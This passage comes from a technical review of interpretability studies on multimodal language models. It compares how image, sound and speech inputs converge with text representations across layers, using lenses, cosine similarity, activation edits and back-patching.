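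No language except English and Chinese accounts for more than 4.3% of the readable words, so the middle layers seem biased towards the model's best-resourced languages. The clips and questions were in English, so the study does not show whether speech in a language such as Khmer would lead to the same concepts. Lee and colleagues found lower similarity for less-resourced languages, which suggests that speech in those languages would lead to the same concepts less reliably.

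## Speech compared with images

The semantic hub hypothesis is that a language model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code, images or sound. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) named it after a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from the separate senses.

Let $M(x)$ be the model's hidden state for an input $x$ at some layer. If $a$ is an image, $b$ a text with the same meaning and $u$ an unrelated text, the hypothesis predicts

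$$\mathrm{sim}(M(a),M(b)) > \mathrm{sim}(M(a),M(u)).$$

This is the definition of convergence used for speech, with a caption in place of the transcript. It is a weak condition because margins of 0.01 and 0.5 both satisfy it. The size of the margin and how it changes with depth are more informative.

Wu and colleagues also propose that a model's dominant language, usually English, anchors the shared space. If so, when Llama 3 reads Chinese, the logit lens should favour the English word for what comes next over the Chinese one, and it did between layers 17 and 31. They couldn't run this comparison on the image model LLaVA or on SALMONN because those models' vocabularies contain only text, but it is possible in models with speech units. Sternberg and colleagues describe a shift in SIMS from speech units to text tokens and back. This is a version of the same test, though the much larger text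 vocabulary makes the shift hard to interpret.

Wu and colleagues tested two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 photographs with captions. At each layer, they compared the similarity of matching pairs with the average for mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were more similar in both models. They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. LLaVA divides an image into 576 patches, each with one position in the input. In some middle layers, the most likely word at more than 20% of these positions was the name of the colour. However, the prompt asked about the colour before the image appeared, so the states at the image positions could have picked up the word "color" through attention. To check for a general preference for colour words, Wu and colleagues compared the result with how often "white" came up, but they used no other colour for this check.

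### Duck calls and transcripts

The audio test used 1,000 ten-second clips from VGGSound, whose labels describe sounds, such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". In SALMONN's middle layers, clips were more similar to their own labels than to other labels. These labels describe the source of a sound, much as a caption describes a picture, so the result doesn't show whether speech is similar to its transcript. Even if a clip contained speech, the test would compare it with a description of the sound rather than with the words spoken.

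Mousavi and colleagues found no match between SALMONN's speech states and the correct transcript, but this is compatible with the VGGSound result. The VGGSound test requires only one vector per clip that points roughly towards the right description, whereas the transcript test requires each third-of-a-second window to point to a particular word. SALMONN also has a separate encoder for sounds other than speech, so it may receive a duck's call in a more useful form than a spoken sentence.

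Wu and colleagues went on to test whether SALMONN uses the match. They played 1,000 animal sounds and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13 they changed the hidden states to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the output vector for the animal's name, $w_{\text{new}}$ is the vector for another animal's name and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Changing a mammal to a non-mammal made "no" more likely, and the opposite change made "yes" more likely. If the edit had only damaged the model, it would probably have pushed both groups the same way.

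This is close to the France-and-Italy test that would settle whether models use a shared code for spoken words, but Wu and colleagues don't say whether they changed only the positions that held the sound. If they also changed the written question, the later layers might have picked up the new animal from the question.

Their image experiment is cleaner. They showed two-coloured pictures to the Chameleon model and replaced the hidden states at the positions of one colour with a vector for a third colour. The edit counted as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, so a general bias towards one word was not enough. At the best layer, the edit succeeded in more than 80% of 48 cases.

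### One measure for pictures, video and sound

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, applied the same measurements to images, video and audio. They froze the language model Vicuna-7B and trained a small adapter for each dataset, using encoders that had not been trained to match text. The audio came from the AudioCaps, Clotho and Clotho-AQA collections, and was again paired with descriptions of sounds or questions about them, not transcripts.

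Shukor and Cord's main similarity score is the cosine between averaged states, the same formula that Xiang and colleagues applied to speech. The score rises with depth in both studies. These results are directly comparable, but the score doesn't distinguish matching content from a component shared by all states. Shukor and Cord found such components, with text states pointing in roughly one direction and image, video and audio states each having directions of their own.

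The updates that layers add to the hidden states were more alike across input types than the states were. In Vicuna, the cosine similarity between non-text inputs and text was about 0.1 for the hidden states and up to 0.45 for the outputs inside a layer. This could happen if a layer adds much the same vector to every state, and the same explanation is possible for the speech updates that Hsu and colleagues compared in Qwen2.5-Omni.

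Shukor and Cord also compared which of the language model's weights matter most for each kind of input. They kept the top 50% or 70% of weights for each dataset, then measured the overlap between two datasets by dividing the number of weights kept for both by the number kept for at least one. Two image datasets scored 0.69, and an image and a sound dataset scored almost as high, at 0.67. Images and written captions scored 0.65. Random selections would score 0.33 when keeping 50% of the weights and 0.54 when keeping 70%. Some overlap above these levels is expected because the ranking depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input.

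### Transcripts and captions

A spoken sentence has one transcript, apart from details such as punctuation. A photograph of a living room could have the caption "a cat on a couch", "a grey sofa by a window" or many others, none of which mentions everything in the picture.

| | Spoken sentence | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | One transcript | Many possible captions |
| Order | Words follow one another in time | Patches have places but no order in time |
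| What one position should match | The word being spoken | An object, a colour, a texture or nothing with a name |
| How to score a match | Exact word | Object label or a judge's opinion |
| Possible controls | Wrong transcript, shuffled words | Wrong caption, wrong object label |

Researchers can test speech against its transcript word by word, but they can't test an image against its caption this way. "Sofa" matches a picture of a couch as well as "couch" does, so a successful test with images shows that the model has represented a concept.

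A match with the exact word is more specific but is weaker evidence of shared meaning, because a model could link the sound of "couch" to its spelling without representing what a couch is. Some of the evidence from speech units suggests that matches reflect sound, such as "line" appearing for "lime". The Chinese and Spanish words that Fan and colleagues found in Qwen3-Omni suggest that matches reflect concepts, but many of their clips were not speech.

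Pictures of text fall between speech and other images because they have a transcript. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, the latent lens returns the exact words printed in an image, while the logit lens tends to return plausible next words. A modality gap can still exist, even when the transcript is exact and all the content is visible. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave models sums such as "56 + 14" either as text or as a picture of the same characters. Qwen2-VL-7B solved 99.2% of the sums given as text and 67.6% of those given as pictures.

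### The latent lens on patches and speech units

The latent lens's main result was 68% for image patches and 68% for spoken prompts in the SIMS model. The two studies counted different things, so the match is a coincidence.

| | Krojer and colleagues, images | Sternberg and colleagues, speech |
|---|---|---|
| Text states for comparison | Individual words in captions, from eight layers | One average per word, from the same layer |
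| Candidates considered | Top five | Top ten |
| What counts as correct | A judge finds that at least one word fits | The exact word is among them |
| What the percentage counts | Patches, averaged over layers | Words found at any position and any layer |

The image study accepts a wider range of words than the speech study but is stricter about where they appear. GPT-5, the judge, accepted words for something in the patch, something elsewhere in the image or a related idea. It agreed fairly well with human annotators (kappa 0.68), but the results reported for the main experiments don't show how often it would accept words chosen for a different image. A fair comparison would score speech at each position and layer separately, or score image patches by the exact name of a labelled object.

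In both studies, though, an encoder didn't need to learn from text for its output to become readable. Krojer and colleagues trained adapters for nine combinations of three language models and three image encoders, leaving the rest frozen. One encoder, DINOv2, had learned only from images, yet most of its patches were interpretable. SIMS likewise builds its speech units from HuBERT, which learned without transcripts. Text came in later, through captions for the image adapters and interleaved data for SIMS.

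In most of the nine combinations, 60% to 85% of image patches were readable at every layer, including the input. An image encoder has already processed the whole picture before the patches enter the language model, while a single speech unit in SIMS carries little context when it enters. Audio models that take continuous vectors would therefore be a better comparison for images than SIMS.

### Early states and middle layers

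Krojer and colleagues found that image patches at the input most resemble text states from the middle of the network, an effect they call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo-7B and the SigLIP encoder, patches at layer 0 were closest to text at layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and the same encoder, patches from every layer were closest to text at layer 16. These layer numbers are approximate because the lens stored only eight layers, and the nearest stored layers to 16 were 8 and 24.

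The image models built on Llama 3 tended to match one text layer throughout. LLaMA-Omni similarly matched text layer 15 at every speech layer on SpeechMMLU, and on BBH Hsu and colleagues found that its best matches fell on only three text layers. But they used CKA, while the latent lens compares directions, and the early speech layers of Qwen2.5-Omni show no such match.

A constant best match might mean only that the states hardly change. Krojer and colleagues report that image states change very little across layers, and Shukor and Cord found that image, video and audio states changed less than text states and were often longer vectors. The same update turns a long vector less than a short one. For example, an update of length 5 turns a perpendicular state of length 5 by 45 degrees, but one of length 50 by less than 6 degrees. Qwen2-Audio's raw speech states are also very long, so speech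 may show the same effect in that model.

### Words that appear late in image patches

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, using 170 photographs that each showed a large labelled object. At the best layer for each image, the top word was the object's name at an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. That layer was 25.7 out of 33 on average. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the averages were 6.5% and layer 25.1 out of 29. Choosing the best layer separately for each image inflates both percentages somewhat. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports a similar progression for a single plate, with uninformative words in the early layers and "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

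The closest speech result is Billa's for Ultravox, where words from the transcript also became readable only in the late layers. Billa counted any word from the transcript as a match, while Neo and colleagues counted only one name, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable. Both studies read the top word at each position with the same lens, however, so the late rise can still be compared.

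Neo and colleagues also tested where LLaVA keeps information about an object. They replaced the input vectors for the object's patches and their neighbours, about 33 on average, with a mean vector. Depending on the task, LLaVA then failed on 51% to 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random patches caused failures on at most 2%. An object's position in the image can therefore help locate the information about it, somewhat as word times do for speech, even though patches have no order in time.

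In a further experiment, they blocked attention from the final prompt position to the object's patches and their immediate neighbours. Among bands of about ten layers, blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy the most, to 82% of its original level. The object's name is easiest to read slightly later, around layer 26. Fan and colleagues' patching test showed a similar mismatch in Qwen3-Omni, though mostly with clips that were not mainly speech. In both models, a word can become most readable after the model has used the underlying information for its answer.

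### Moving late image states to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues argue that this delay explains part of the accuracy gap between images and text. They gave three models five tasks, each in a written and a visual version, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture. For each image position, they took the highest cosine similarity with any position in the written version. The average of these values rose with depth, but generally became high only after information from the image had moved to later positions.

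They tested the explanation by back-patching, which runs the model once, saves the image states from a later layer $s$, and inserts them at an earlier layer $d$ in a second run:

$$h_i^{(d)} \leftarrow h_i^{(s)}, \qquad d < s.$$

After back-patching, the remaining layers process image states that already resemble text. Accuracy on the visual tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, so Nikankin and colleagues also tested it on text inputs. Text gained less than images in about 79% of cases.

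The control supports their explanation, but 4.6 points is probably an overestimate, because they tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. One of the 15 combinations, Pixtral-12B on recognising the mood of a scene, gained 17.8 points, and the average without it would be about 3.7. In Qwen2-VL, the best source for two tasks was layer 11 of 28, which is not a late layer. Some of the benefit may come from repeating useful processing rather than from importing a text-like form.

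The same experiment on speech would be most interesting in Qwen2-Audio, where speech states resemble text states only near the output. It should help less in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose speech states already resemble text in the middle layers and whose answers diverge later. The speech interventions by Xiang and colleagues don't test this because they used directions taken from text states. Fan and colleagues copied audio states between runs, but kept them at the same layers.

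Nikankin and colleagues also identified the attention heads and neurons that mattered most in each version of a task, and found that images and text shared an average of only 18% of them. Swapping the components that processed the question between versions barely affected performance, but swapping those that processed the image or its written equivalent reduced performance to the level achieved with random components. Shukor and Cord found a large overlap, but they compared at least half of the model's weights, while Nikankin and colleagues selected an average of 7% of components for text and 15% for images. Two inputs can use most of the same network while relying on different parts for the most important steps.

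### Like-for-like comparisons

Several results look alike for images and audio, but only some rest on the same measurement.

| Similarity | Images | Audio | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input matches its own text better than other text | Wu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, sounds | Same measure, different models |
| Raw cosine with text rises with depth | Shukor and Cord | Shukor and Cord, sounds; Xiang and colleagues, speech | Same formula, different training for speech |
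| Inputs depend on overlapping weights | Shukor and Cord | Shukor and Cord, sounds | Same measure and language model |
| Words become readable in late layers | Neo and colleagues | Billa, speech | Same lens, different scoring |
| States lie close to text states of a fitting word | Krojer and colleagues | Sternberg and colleagues, speech | Related lenses, different references and scoring |
| Early states match a middle text layer | Krojer and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues, speech | Different measures |

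Raw cosine similarity is the only score used for both images and speech, but it is also the result most easily explained by a component common to all states. The better-controlled comparison, which subtracts the score for mismatched text, covers images and sounds but not speech. It supports a shared representation of concepts from images and sounds, but leaves open whether spoken words reach that representation in the same way.

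Models that accept both images and speech could close this gap, because they process both through the same layers. Studies of such models have looked at questions other than how similar the image and speech states are to text. *OmniDrop* (2026) measured how attention from text spreads over audio and video in Qwen2.5-Omni. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the most attended fifth of positions received less than 60% of this attention in the early layers and more than 70% in some layers from the middle onwards. *Who Says What* (2026) traced how the same family of models links speakers to what they say, and found that changing the content had the largest effect in the deepest layers.

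A test in one of these models could use a photograph of a couch, a picture of the printed word "couch" and a recording of someone saying it. Researchers could compare the states for each input with the text states for "couch", "sofa" and "coach" at every layer. If the photograph matched "couch" and "sofa" equally well, while the recording matched "couch" best and "coach" second, the model would be representing the photograph as a concept and the recording as a word form. If the recording's states became more similar to those for "sofa" in the middle layers, speech and images would be converging on meaning.
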